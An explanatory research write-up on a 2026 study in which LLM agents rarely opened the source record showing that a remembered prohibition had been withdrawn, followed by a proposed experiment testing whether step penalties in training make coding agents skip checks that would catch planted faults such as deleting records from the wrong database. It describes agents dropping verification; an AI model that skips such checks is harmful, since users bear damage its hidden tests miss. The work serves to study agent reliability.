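An agent can use every available check and still miss the one that matters. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line notes from earlier work at a simulated business. The agents could open the source records behind two of the notes before making a decision.

According to one note, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and should not be used again. In half of the conditions, a newer record had withdrawn this ban, but the note hadn't changed. An agent could find this out only by opening the record behind the note. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

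In the main run, six models opened that record in 20.1% of attempts. When Nakayashiki replaced the bad result and the prohibition with neutral text, they opened it in 66.9%. The models may have treated the prohibition as settled, but the study doesn't establish why they skipped the record.

When the prohibition was out of date, 77.3% of decisions still followed it. Agents that had opened the critical record made the right decision in all 32 cases, while the others did so in 2 of 118. Nakayashiki then assigned one of the two lookups to that record, and correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. In a test of ten other models, they rose from 92 to 247 out of 250. When the prohibition was still valid, the forced lookup hardly changed the decisions of the original six models.

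Another experiment varied the number of lookups.

| Records the agent could open | Opened the critical record | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

Cutting lookups from four to two halved the number of checks but reduced the chance of making the critical check by about four fifths. Every agent in the main run used both of its lookups, so counting checks would not have distinguished agents that found the newer record from those that missed it.

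In a version with three notes that stated limits, Nakayashiki corrected most of the problem by adding one sentence that told agents to prefer notes limiting one of the options under consideration. With two lookups, correct decisions rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each note had no clear benefit.

The outdated note in that version limited the tempting option, so the instruction pointed agents towards the right record. The instruction might help less when the outdated information is elsewhere. The study also covers only two invented business scenarios and doesn't show how often real notes go out of date. The agents had a fixed limit on lookups and no penalty in training, so the results don't show what a step penalty would teach. But they do suggest that an agent allowed fewer checks may not keep the most valuable ones.

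### An experiment to settle the question

A developer could test whether step penalties cause coding agents to drop useful checks by training copies of one model with penalties of 0, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 per step. The developer would do five runs at each penalty with different random seeds, and all 25 runs would use the same tasks, number of updates and reward for success. These runs would compute advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. A few extra runs with the division would show how much group normalization adds to the penalty's effect.

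The training tasks would contain no planted faults, because training on them could lead agents to keep the checks whose loss the experiment is meant to detect. After training, each agent would attempt a set of ordinary tasks and copies of them with planted faults. Some faults would make the hidden tests fail, and others would cause damage that those tests can't detect, such as deleting records from the wrong database.

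The main comparison would use saved versions of the agents that succeed equally often on the ordinary tasks. Otherwise, a heavily penalized agent might miss more faults only because it had become worse at coding. Comparing the agents after equal amounts of training would show the penalty's total effect, including any loss of skill.

If agents with larger penalties caught fewer planted faults but did equally well on ordinary tasks, the penalty would be the likely cause. If they ran fewer tests but caught just as many faults, the tests they skipped were probably unnecessary. If even the agents trained without a penalty caught fewer faults than the original model, something else in the training was also making them less careful.

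The number of seeds limits how small an effect the experiment could detect. Suppose the share of faults caught varies between runs at the same penalty with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With five runs per penalty level, the difference between two levels has a standard error of about three points, so the experiment could detect a ten-point drop but not a two-point one.

A follow-up could tell the same agents to verify their work before submitting. If they then caught the faults, they would still know how to check but have stopped doing it unprompted, and an operator could restore the checks with a prompt. Another set of training runs could plant faults in 5%, 12.5% and 25% of tasks. Measuring both the faults caught and the unnecessary checks on clean tasks would show which rate keeps agents cautious with the fewest unnecessary checks.

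Lamb and colleagues have already trained small models, with four and nine billion parameters, as agents under many different penalties, using one seed per setting. A practical way to start the experiment would be to repeat a few of those runs with more seeds and test the agents on planted faults.
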